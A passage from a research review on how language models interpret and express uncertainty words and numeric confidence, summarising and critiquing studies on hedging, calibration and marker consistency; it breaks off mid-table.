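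| Replies without a number | Calm | Anxious | Mild illness | Severe illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 88.5% | 98.5% | 88.8% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 91.8% | 94.2% | 90.8% | 95.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 61.2% | 91.0% | 65.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 42.8% | 23.3% | 38.5% |

(The published figures are for all patients, anxious patients and severe illnesses. The "calm" and "mild" columns assume that each made up half of the questions.)

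Anxious patients got longer answers with fewer numbers, but they probably wanted the numbers. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words.

When Jackson and colleagues insisted on a number, anxiety or severity significantly changed it for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word. Their article doesn't give the direction of these changes, so it's unclear whether they match the human severity effect. In the calm, mild version, the chatbots' numbers were closer to laypeople's than to the official definitions. For example, European drug labels use "common" for side effects that affect 1 to 10% of patients, but the chatbots' average estimates for the word ranged from 16.5 to 65.5%, and laypeople's average is 58.7%.

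When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 probabilities to put into words, it described cancer risks and restaurant forecasts in nearly the same terms. But the prompts asked for a description of a forecast rather than a reply to a frightened patient, so there was little reason for tact.

In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether to treat 67 real cases of brain aneurysms that had not burst. They presented each case as a clinician's summary, as a neutral account by the patient, and as the same account ending with a statement that the patient feared either treatment or going without it.

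All three models gave a clear recommendation for every clinician's summary. When patients wrote their own accounts, Claude Opus 4.6 gave no clear recommendation in 4 cases when the patient wrote neutrally, 7 when the patient feared going untreated and 13 when the patient feared treatment. In ten cases, it recommended treatment when the account was neutral but gave no clear recommendation when the patient feared treatment. No case changed in the opposite direction. This resembles how a tactful doctor might avoid telling patients to do what they dread.

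The other models behaved differently. ChatGPT-5.4 withheld a recommendation in at most one case in any version. When patients feared going untreated, Gemini 3 Pro opened 85% of its answers with empathy but worded them confidently, using only 0.73 hedging words per 100. A patient's fear therefore doesn't necessarily make models hedge more.

### Politeness

Psychologists have explained the severity effect by politeness, so it matters whether models are polite the way people are. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, used a task where someone asks for feedback on a performance. The speaker has a true opinion of zero to three hearts and wants to be informative, kind or both. The model picks one of eight replies, such as "it was bad" or "it wasn't terrible".

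A speaker who wants to be both honest and kind about a terrible performance says that it "wasn't terrible", and large models reproduced this main human habit. GPT-4o's choices correlated with people's at 0.75, compared with only 0.11 for the small Llama-3.1-8B. But models sometimes softened their verdicts even when instructed only to be accurate, and they usually gave the same reply every time where people's replies varied.

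When people and models wrote their own replies, the models used more hedging and indirect language after good performances, when people tended to drop both. Evaluators still preferred the models' replies 66% of the time. But hedging good news makes hedges less informative. If a speaker hedges mainly when the news is bad, the listener can infer bad news from a hedge. A listener who makes the same inference about a model that also hedges good news will think the performance was worse than the model judged it to be.

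These hedges soften opinions rather than state probabilities. The study shows that large models can learn a polite convention and overuse it, but it doesn't show that they say "possibly" when they mean "probably".

### Interpreting a speaker and predicting one

To understand a tactful speaker, a listener has to consider what the speaker would have said in other circumstances. A common model of this in linguistics applies Bayes' rule:

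$$P(\text{meaning} \mid \text{words}) \propto P(\text{words} \mid \text{meaning}) \times P(\text{meaning})$$

The first term on the right is a prediction of what the speaker would say, and the second is how plausible each meaning was beforehand.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a tumour is equally likely to have a 30% or a 70% chance of being malignant. A blunt doctor says "possibly" to 80% of patients at 30% risk and 20% of those at 70% risk. A patient who hears "possibly" should then put the risk at 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38%. A tactful doctor also says "possibly" to 80% of patients at 30% risk, but to 60% of those at 70% risk. A patient who hears "possibly" from this doctor should put the risk at 0.57 × 30 + 0.43 × 70, or about 47%. The severity effect would follow if patients expected more tact about worse illnesses.

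A model could predict the tactful doctor's words correctly and still fail to allow for tact when interpreting them. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues found this kind of gap for prices in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025). If someone says that a kettle cost $10,000, people infer that it was expensive, not that it cost $10,000. Three models from 2024 tended to take such statements too literally, and their interpretations correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53.

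The models did have most of the knowledge they needed. Their estimates of what kettles, watches and laptops normally cost correlated with people's at about 0.9. The researchers also asked the models how likely a speaker was to say each price, given the true price and what the speaker wanted to convey. Combining both sets of answers with a version of the formula above raised the correlation with human interpretations to between 0.76 and 0.80. (They fitted some of the formula's settings to human data, which probably helped.)

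No one has shown the same gap for probability words, but the result suggests how to test the severity effect. A test could ask which word a doctor would use for a 70% risk of a mild illness and of a severe one, and separately ask what the doctor means by "possibly" in each case. If it asked only the second question, a model that knows doctors speak tactfully but doesn't apply that knowledge when interpreting them could appear not to know it.

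### A direct test of directionality

A direct test needs two phrases that express the same probability, one that draws attention to reasons the event might happen, such as "a small possibility", and one that draws attention to reasons it might not, such as "unlikely". "A small probability" would be a worse choice for the positive phrase. In one experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, 43% of people chose a reason against a flood after "a small probability", compared with 21% after "a small possibility".

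Researchers would have to match the positive and negative phrases by probability separately for each model, because models interpret the same word differently. In Jackson and colleagues' study, for example, Grok 2.0 interpreted "possible" as 14% and Gemini 2.0 interpreted it as 56%. Each model would then complete "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because ..." and the same sentence with the matching positive phrase. In separate conversations, it would advise someone who had heard one of the two forecasts. Comparing this advice with its advice after a forecast that gave only a number would show whether the positive phrase encourages action, the negative one discourages it, or both.

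The "because" task, which Teigen calls an "acid test", may be too easy for models. Any competent writer explains why a flood is unlikely by giving reasons it might not happen. Passing would show that the model understands the sentence, but not that the phrase affects its advice.

An older experiment by Teigen does not require matching. In it, one forecaster says it is "possible" that the oil price will reach $20, and another says it is "not quite certain". Two thirds of people thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when told that the price did reach $20, two thirds of another group thought the first had been more right. A model that reduced both phrases to numbers should pick the second forecaster both times.

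| Part of the test | Evidence for models |
|---|---|
| Numbers for positive and negative words | Available for many models |
| "Because" completions | None found |
| Advice after matched phrases | None found; numeric gain and loss frames only |
| Judging which forecaster was more right | None found |
| Choosing a phrase after an estimate has risen or fallen | None found |

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* alone covers 19 models for the first row. The lotteries that Wang and colleagues offered to models come closest to the third row. Qwen2.5-32B assigned a far higher value to a "possible" win than to an "uncertain" one, as directionality would predict, but it may instead treat "uncertain" as a very low probability. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned almost no value to either.

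### A useful convention or a reaction to wording

When wording changes a model's advice, the model may be using a human convention sensibly. A user who writes that an investment has a 40% chance of not paying off, rather than a 60% chance of paying off, may already have doubts, and a good adviser could take those doubts into account.

Some of the evidence is hard to explain as models responding to what a frame usually reveals about a speaker. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models still changed 22.8% of their answers after being told to ignore the phrasing, about three times the rate of random disagreement. Chandramouli and Gernand found that rewording a scenario, while keeping its numbers and its gain or loss frame, could change the size of the framing effect by up to 50 points, more than this explanation would predict. But Zhang and colleagues' overall result hardly changed when they rewrote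 their prompts as ordinary conversation, so it doesn't depend on one unusual template.

When a model chooses the words, readers can learn from a convention only if the choice depends on something they don't already know. Claude stopped recommending treatment to patients who feared it, even though their aneurysms were the same as before. A patient who took this to mean that the medical case for treatment was weak would be mistaken. Adding either fear also moved the three models' recommendations away from the specialists' decisions in 18 cases and towards them in 10.

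It is an open question whether models react to the wording of a probability phrase or infer the speaker's doubts from it. A researcher could test this by telling the model that a coin toss decided whether the forecast said "unlikely" or "a small possibility". The difference in the model's advice between the two wordings should then disappear if the model had been inferring the speaker's doubts, and remain if it was reacting to the wording itself.

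## Whether models' own hedges match their confidence

Calling a flood "unlikely" describes an event in the world, but when a chatbot answers a trivia question with "I think it was 1961", the hedge is about its own answer. There is no known frequency to check this kind of hedge against, so researchers compare it with the model's intrinsic confidence, which they usually estimate by resampling its answers.

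Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested whether hedges matched confidence in five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They used factual questions from Natural Questions, which come from real users, and PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works. When they simply asked the questions, none of the models hedged any answers, even when their answers changed from one sample to the next.

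They then told the models to hedge when they were uncertain, and only then. The models hedged some answers, but their hedges matched their confidence only weakly. They hedged some answers that they gave consistently and flatly stated others that they kept changing. On the faithfulness score, where 1 means that wording and confidence always agree, the best results were 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4, both on PopQA. No model scored above 0.59 on Natural Questions. Showing Gemini Ultra four examples of appropriate wording lowered its PopQA score to 0.53.

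The researchers treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence. That is right for a model that always sounds certain, but not for one that always hedges. If a model expresses every answer with the same decisiveness d, its average score over all confidence levels c is

$$\int_0^1 \bigl(1-|d-c|\bigr)\,dc = 1-\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}$$

which is 0.5 for d = 1 but 0.75 for d = 0.5. A model that began every answer with "it's about fifty-fifty, but" would have beaten all five models, although its hedge would tell the reader nothing. The weak correlation between wording and confidence is therefore better evidence of a problem than the low scores are.

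### Newer models and reasoning

Many later models still hedge badly when nobody asks them to, but some improve a lot when the prompt asks for hedges. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) scored hedges against accuracy rather than intrinsic confidence. They converted each hedged answer to a number with a small model trained on people's ratings, then computed the AUROC. The figures below are for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult.

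| Model | AUROC, plain prompt | AUROC, told to hedge when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need explicit prompting to express it, and they present this as contradicting the 2024 result. Their instruction to hedge came from the 2024 study, so its wording probably doesn't explain the difference. However, they counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, while the 2024 study left refusals out. A model in their study could therefore score well partly by declining questions it would have got wrong. The prompt also doesn't work for every model, since GPT-5 hardly improved with it. In a separate test, letting GPT-5 reason for about 1,000 tokens per question made its hedges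 more informative, with or without the instruction.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues scored the wording of each step in models' written reasoning, and compared two small models with versions that had gone through reasoning training. The training alone did not make the wording match the models' confidence any better. Prompts that had helped ordinary models also mostly failed to help reasoning models. But Yona, Geva and Matias cite two studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models did. The results may differ because a model's hedges can match its confidence poorly in its reasoning steps but well in its final answer.

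Gani and colleagues also found that the answer depends on how one estimates intrinsic confidence. They applied three estimators to the same reasoning. On a set of expert-level exam questions, the model QwQ-32B had an average confidence of 0.82 by a method that uses its internal activations, 0.70 by resampling and 0.61 by token probabilities. The average decisiveness of its wording was 0.55. On average, the model sounded far less sure than it was by the first estimate and only slightly less sure by the last. But gaps in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. The faithfulness scores, which compare wording and confidence step by step, were nearly the same, at 0.71 for the first estimate and 0.74 for the last. (The model got 11% of the questions right, so it was overconfident by any of the three estimates.)

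The averages differ partly because of units, since the token method divides an average log-probability by 8 and caps the result at 1. But the estimators also ranked the models' faithfulness differently. The studies of hedging below use either resampling alone or accuracy, so their results might change with other estimators. Attempts to repair hedges also depend on how confidence is estimated. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method for adjusting a model's wording after it has answered, and states that the method can be no better than the confidence estimate it starts from.

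### Whether models have a code of their own

Models may score low on faithfulness because they use hedges consistently but differently from people. Liu and Cohan tested this in May 2026 by calculating marker internal confidence, a model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contain a given marker.

Suppose a model says "probably" in four answers to a trivia quiz, and resampling gives these answers confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The marker internal confidence of "probably" is their average, 0.65. If the model says "probably" four more times with the same spread of confidence, 0.65 will be off by 0.15 on average. If the model then says "probably" in four answers to a science quiz, with confidences of 1.0, 1.0, 0.95 and 0.85, the average is 0.95, and someone using the trivia quiz's 0.65 would be off by 0.30 on average.

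Liu and Cohan did this for 13 models on 11 datasets, with up to 5,000 questions in each part of a dataset. They told the models to hedge precisely and to use at most one marker per sentence. To estimate the confidence of each sentence, they had a judge model compare it with 20 further answers. Another model picked out the markers and merged close variants, such as "possible" and "possibly". The researchers treated the absence of a hedge as one more marker.

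For Qwen3-32B, an open model, the paper gives the values of six markers on every dataset. Four of the markers and four of the datasets are enough to show the problem:

| Marker | SimpleQA (hard facts) | PopQA (obscure facts) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | SciQ (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
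| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The model was much more confident when it said "possibly" about school science than when it said "probably" about a difficult factual question. Within SimpleQA, the average confidence levels for the four markers are all within 0.11 of each other, while individual sentences with the same marker typically vary by about 0.15 around their average. A single "possibly" or "probably" on that dataset is therefore a very weak indicator of the model's confidence.

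Other models have similar problems to different degrees. The table below gives the average error when a marker's value comes from the same dataset and when it comes from a different one. The last two columns give the rank correlation between datasets, which is 1 if the markers always come in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. (GPT-5 and the Gemini models here are no longer their makers' newest.)

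| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Rank correlation | Rank correlation among hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

GPT-5's error more than doubles when the dataset changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors are small, but a model can have small errors without using its markers well. If its answers rarely change on resampling, its confidence is near 1 almost everywhere, so any marker predicts it accurately. Gemini 3.1 Pro's marker values are indeed close together, with a standard deviation of only 8% of the mean on an average dataset, compared with 16% for GPT-5 and 29% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and Cohan found that more capable models tend to have marker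 values that are more stable but also closer together.

Liu and Cohan tried a prompt that described the models as having excellent self-awareness, but it didn't help. The values moved closer together in all four models they tried it on. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the standard deviation fell from 22% to 15% of the mean.

### Why the ranking looks stable

Most of the models seem to keep their markers in a fairly stable order, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more. But much of this comes from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, all except Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-1.7B.

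Some invented ranks show how one category can have such a large effect. Suppose a model uses four hedges on two datasets, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 on the first and 2, 4, 1, 3 on the second. The differences in rank are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so their squares add up to 10, and the usual formula for n items gives

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{60}{60} = 0$$

The two orders are unrelated. Adding the unhedged sentences, which have the highest confidence on both datasets, raises the correlation to 1 − 60/120 = 0.5, because the squared rank differences still add up to 10 but there are now five items. A reader could therefore learn something about such a model's confidence from whether it hedged, but nothing from which hedge it chose.

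Even an unhedged sentence does not always signal high confidence. In Liu and Cohan's examples from GPT-5's answers on SciQ, unhedged sentences have an average confidence of 0.74, while those with "most likely" have 0.81, even though a reader would naturally trust the unhedged ones more.

However, the rank correlations make some models look more erratic than they are. They give the same weight to a swap between hedges at 0.57 and 0.58 as to one between hedges at 0.3 and 0.9, and several of Qwen3-32B's markers are nearly tied. The model's use of "possibly" is more consistent than its correlation of 0.27 suggests. On each of the 11 datasets, "possibly" has the lowest value of the six published markers or is within 0.03 of the lowest. So the model seems to reserve "possibly" for answers it is less sure of, relative to others in the same dataset.

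### What a shifting average can hide

Liu and Cohan conclude that models do not follow a consistent rule of their own for using markers. Their averages can't quite establish this, because a marker's average can shift even if the rule for using it stays the same. For example, a speaker might say "probably" whenever their confidence is between 0.5 and 1. On a hard quiz, most of these cases might lie near 0.6, and on an easy one near 0.95. The marker's average would then be about 0.35 higher on the easy quiz under the same rule.

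Such a broad rule would still make "probably" a poor guide to the speaker's confidence. A model with a broad rule needs finer distinctions between its hedges, while a model whose rule changes from task to task needs a stable one. To tell the two cases apart, researchers could compare only sentences with the same intrinsic confidence, say 0.8, and check whether the model uses the same hedges for them on every dataset.

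The consistency check may also distort some values, because the published prompt gives the judge the whole sentence, including the hedge. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", and the sentence received a confidence of 1.00, although the average for "uncertain" on the same dataset is 0.35. The model may have named Belgrade every time, or the judge may have found nothing in the other answers that conflicted with being uncertain. If weak claims are harder to contradict, the method will overstate confidence for the weakest hedges and push the values closer together. The 2024 study avoided this by extracting the claim without its hedge first.

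The study also measured only hedges that the prompt had asked for. This was necessary because models that never hedge have no marker values to measure, but unprompted hedges may follow a different pattern.

### Judging hedges by accuracy

In the 2026 conference paper *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan and colleagues instead asked how well a model's markers predict whether its answer is right. They first compiled the table of human values, which covers 115 markers with an average of 336 ratings each. The table merges studies that used percentages, ranges and a seven-point scale, which leaves a few oddities, such as a lower value for "absolutely certain" (0.92) than for "certain" (0.962).

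They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 include markers in their answers to questions, and scored each answer by the average human value of its markers. In two of DeepSeek's answers, the marker did not match how consistently the model answered. It was "not completely confident" that looking into sunlight can trigger a sneeze, although this was correct and five further samples all agreed. On a medical question it was "fairly confident" of a wrong diagnosis, although five samples were split between three diagnoses.

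The human table still worked better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4o on SciQ, the table's AUROC was about five percentage points higher than those of two common measures based on sampling and token probabilities. So these models use uncertainty markers somewhat as people do, at least when a prompt asks for them.

The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, so wrong answers tended to have more confident wording than right ones. Duan and colleagues therefore fitted a second table to the models' own results, which raised the AUROC to about 0.6. Reversing the order of the human table would have raised it about as much, to 1 − 0.41 = 0.59, so the fitted table may have captured little more than GPT-4o's tendency to word its wrong answers more confidently.

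### What a fitted value means

To fit the second table, the researchers gave each marker a value between 0 and 1 and adjusted the values to predict which answers were right. If an answer has an average marker value of c, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the fit minimizes the total of

$$-z\log c-(1-z)\log(1-c)$$

over all answers. (They added a small term that pulls similar-looking markers together. It compares runs of three characters, or so the description suggests, in which case it also pulls "likely" towards "unlikely".)

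If each answer contains a single marker, and we leave the extra term aside, the best value for "likely" is the share of answers containing it that are right. If a model uses "likely" 100 times on an easy quiz and is right 95 times, the fitted value is 0.95. If it is right only 45 times out of 100 on a hard quiz, the value is 0.45. An easy dataset therefore raises the value of every marker, whatever the model's confidence was when it used them. The table compares how accurate models are when they use a word with how people interpret that word, although the paper describes it as a comparison of what models and people mean by the same words.

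Many of the published values are hard to read even as accuracies.

| Marker | People | GPT-4o, SciQ | GPT-3.5-Turbo, SciQ | GPT-3.5-Turbo, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 | 0.880 | – |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 | – | – |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 | – | 0.997 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 | 0.720 | 0.908 |
| not completely confident | – | – | 0.760 | 0.003 |

The extreme values for "likely" probably come from how the fit works. An answer can contain several markers, and the fit only has to get their average right, so it can push one marker to 0 and another to 1 without either value meaning much by itself. A few answers may also decide the value of a rare marker. Taken literally, the values would mean that GPT-4o was always wrong when it said "likely" about school science, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo was almost always right when it said "likely" about medical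 exam questions.

The value of 0.355 for "very likely", which gave the paper its title, looks particularly doubtful. Eight of GPT-4o's phrases, including "because", "can" and "closely tied", have exactly this value, probably because the data contained too little information to tell their meanings apart.

Some of these phrases are not uncertainty markers. They are probably in the table because the researchers asked each model to list the markers it had used. The prompt also gave the models a list of markers and told them to use such phrases in their answers. A model might then add a marker because the prompt asks for one, whether or not it is unsure. That would weaken any link between its markers and its confidence, so these values are weak evidence of how the same models hedge in ordinary conversation.

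According to the paper's introduction, models often associate terms like "possible" with significantly lower uncertainty than people do, but the fitted tables don't support this claim either, because none of the published ones include the word. The best support is Qwen3-32B's average confidence when it used "possibly", which was 0.50 or more on nine of the 11 datasets in Liu and Cohan's study, while people put the word at 0.38. On HaluEval the model's average was 0.24, so the claim doesn't hold on every dataset even for this model.

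Fitted tables can help predict errors even if their individual values don't make sense. On SciQ, tables fitted to one model's answers also predicted other models' errors, with AUROC values of 0.60 to 0.72. This suggests that the models share some habits in choosing markers and that their choices aren't simply random, although some of those habits may come from the prompt they all received.

### Shifted words and unstable ones

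People use "possible" for outcomes far rarer than the 50% they say it means, but the word is still informative. A listener who knows about this habit can work out that "possibly 3.5 hours" of battery life means the top of the range. The same correction works for statements about diets and shrinking jeans.

Users cannot correct for Qwen3-32B's "probably" in this way. A user who learned from hard factual questions that it means 0.58 would underestimate the model's confidence about school science, where it means 0.96. To interpret the word correctly, the user would have to know how hard the question was for the model, which is what the hedge was supposed to indicate.

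This contrast is less certain than it looks, because the human and model results come from different tasks. People in the battery experiments described data in front of them, and none of these studies measured how sure people were of their own answers when they said "probably". The average confidence behind people's "probably" might also rise on easy quizzes. People's use of "possible" also varies, since the rent they call possible depends on whether the listener is letting a flat or looking for one. But listeners usually know which of these they are doing, whereas they seldom know how hard a question is for a chatbot.

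Models also seem less consistent than people in the direction of their error. In the extremity effect, people choose values at the ends of a distribution without being asked to. Models in the 2024 study answered plain questions without hedging, so they overstated their confidence whenever they were unsure. When Liu and Cohan told Qwen3-32B to hedge, it understated its confidence, using "possibly" for science answers in which its average confidence was 0.86. An instruction that the user may never see can therefore affect whether a model sounds too sure or not sure enough.

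## Asking models for confidence in words or in numbers

A researcher can ask a model to state how sure it is, either in words or as a number. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) traces this practice to two earlier papers. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans showed that a model could be trained to state probabilities that roughly follow its accuracy. In 2023, Tian and colleagues simply asked chatbots for their confidence and found that the replies were better calibrated than the chatbots' token probabilities.

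Three kinds of request are common. The first two rows of the table describe the prompts that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used. The third describes the prompt that Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used on 80 models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*.

| Form | What the prompt asks for | How the reply becomes a number |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | How confident the model is that its answer is correct, from 0 to 100% | Taken at face value |
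| Phrase list | The same, as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" | Equal steps: 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.83, 1 |
| Free text | An answer that the model hedges if it is uncertain | A second model reads the reply and scores it from 0 to 1 |

### How the dictionary changes the score

To score a phrase, researchers need a dictionary, meaning a table that assigns each phrase a probability. Suppose a model marks 100 answers "likely", and 60 of them are right. It marks another 100 "unlikely", and 20 of those are right. The calibration error then depends on the dictionary:

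| Value of "likely" | Value of "unlikely" | Error in each group | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 20% | 12 and 0 points | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 30% | 20 and 10 points | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 20% | 0 and 0 points | 0 | 0.71 |

The model's answers and words are the same in every row. The first two dictionaries are both fairly close to values researchers have measured in people, but the model looks more than twice as badly calibrated with one as with the other. The models in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tended to read "unlikely" as a higher probability than people do, so using a model's own reading would give a different result again. The third dictionary is fitted to the model's own results, so its perfect score isn't evidence about calibration unless the researcher tests the dictionary on new questions.

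AUROC stays the same because the order of the words does. There are 80 right answers and 120 wrong ones. A random right answer has the stronger word with probability 60/80 × 80/120 = 0.5, and the two words are the same with probability 60/80 × 40/120 + 20/80 × 80/120 = 0.417. Ties count half, so

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.417 = 0.71$$

With a longer list of phrases, two dictionaries may also order them differently, which changes AUROC too. For example, the dictionary fitted to GPT-4o's science answers in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* ranks "almost certain" below "I think". It also gives "pretty sure" a value of 1.000 and "I'm pretty sure" 0.742, a difference readers would not expect.

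### Crowding and round numbers

Percentages don't need to be defined the way words do, but models use very few different ones. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for confidence on the usual scale from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of the responses.

The problem can be worse in small models. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions. The model gave a confidence at or near the maximum for 97.7% of them but got only 57.2% right. Its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554, where 0.5 is chance).

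Crowding at one high value limits how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even when the few lower numbers are well chosen. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and states 95% confidence in 90 of its answers, including all 60 right ones. The ten answers with lower confidence are all wrong, but the other 30 wrong answers are tied with the right ones, so the AUROC is only (10 + 0.5 × 30)/40 = 0.625.

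Gemma's token probabilities and internal activations carried better information about its answers than its percentages did. A measure based on the probabilities of its first token had an AUROC of 0.701, and a simple classifier that Cacioli trained on the activations reached 0.837 at best.

Changing the scale can help. Dai and Wang found that models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale. They used meta-d′, a measure from psychology that accounts for the difficulty of the questions. Strongly compressing the ends of the scale made the separation worse. Models also kept choosing round numbers even when the range was irregular.

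Numeric confidence therefore depends partly on the range that the researcher offers. If a model computed a precise probability and then reported it, a scale with 21 whole numbers should convey slightly less information than one with 101. The opposite happened, possibly because models have stronger habits on the familiar 0–100 scale, where "95%" is a stock phrase. Models do at least share a preference for round values with the people in Kucharski's quiz.

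Cacioli tried to remove the crowding through training. Gemma answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The planned version used only questions where the model's most common answer was right. It failed, with an AUROC of 0.509, because nearly all the remaining examples had a target of 95%.

A second version, which Cacioli had not planned in advance, kept all the questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. But the model stated almost nothing except 5% and 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% when it stated 95%. Most of its training examples were at one extreme or the other, so it had few examples of anything in between. The training also lowered its accuracy on trivia by 7.5 points.

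The retrained model used its two percentages, 5% and 95%, much like the words "unlikely" and "likely". So numbers, like words, can need translating into probabilities. A reader who took the model's percentages literally would be off by about 18 points each time, but could avoid this error by reading 95% as 77% and 5% as 22%.

### Three comparisons with different winners

Tao and colleagues made the largest comparison and concluded that words work better. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. They asked each model to give a short explanation, an answer and a percentage in a single reply, and to hedge the answer if it was uncertain. They then removed the percentage and had Llama 4 Maverick score the remaining text. Averaged over the 80 models, these scores did roughly 10% better than the next best method on both calibration and discrimination.

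The average hides a large difference between weak and strong models:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, number | ECE, wording | AUROC, number | AUROC, wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 26% | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.495 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 0.361 | 0.334 | 0.599 | 0.755 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.755 | 0.747 |
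| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.776 | 0.741 |

Wording wins easily for the weak models, but for the strong ones the two forms are about equal or numbers are better. (All of these models are from 2025 or earlier.)

Another odd result is that Mistral-7B's wording separates right from wrong answers as well as DeepSeek-R1's does. Tao and colleagues partly explain this by noting that small models often ignored the instructions or expressed no uncertainty, and that the judge tended to give such replies low confidence. Many of these replies were also wrong, so the judge's scores predicted errors even though the model had expressed no doubt.

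The judge's own knowledge may have contributed too. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, gets 79% of these questions right, and it saw the question and the model's explanation. It may have given lower scores to answers it could tell were wrong, much as the models' own knowledge influenced how they read "possible" in Belem and colleagues' study. Tao and colleagues tested the judge only on statements that nobody could check, such as that someone's boss owns a blue car, so their test could not have detected this effect.

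Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, got the opposite result. They gave four models 500 questions from each of several datasets and compared three ways of asking for numbers against a fixed list of phrases. The averages below cover three datasets of open questions. For the last two columns, they asked five times and combined the replies.

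| Request | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, five replies | ECE, five replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a number | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.808 | 0.121 |
| Two candidate answers with numbers | 0.746 | 0.210 | 0.820 | 0.119 |
| Several candidates and "none of the above", adding up to 1 | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.825 | 0.086 |
| One answer with a phrase | 0.698 | 0.254 | 0.790 | 0.146 |

Phrases came last in every column, and also on multiple-choice questions. But they were only slightly worse than a single number, and the gaps between different ways of asking for numbers were much larger. For example, Qwen3-4B got about 26% of the questions right in HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining several facts, and its calibration error with a single number was 0.643. So it must have claimed about 90% confidence on average. When it had to divide its confidence among several candidates and "none of the above",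 the error fell to 0.198. None of these comparisons had models divide their confidence this way when they answered in phrases.

As in Tao and colleagues' study, numbers worked best for the stronger models. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, a single number beat a phrase on every dataset of open questions, in both calibration and discrimination. For the two smaller Qwen3 models, phrases gave lower calibration error than single numbers in four of six cases.

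In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study, phrases did better than percentages. The researchers tested six open models on MMLU, which has four options per question and is easier than MMLU-Pro. They also included P(True), the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether an answer is true. The table gives the average calibration errors for base models and for tuned models, which have had further training to make them assistants.

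| ECE | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
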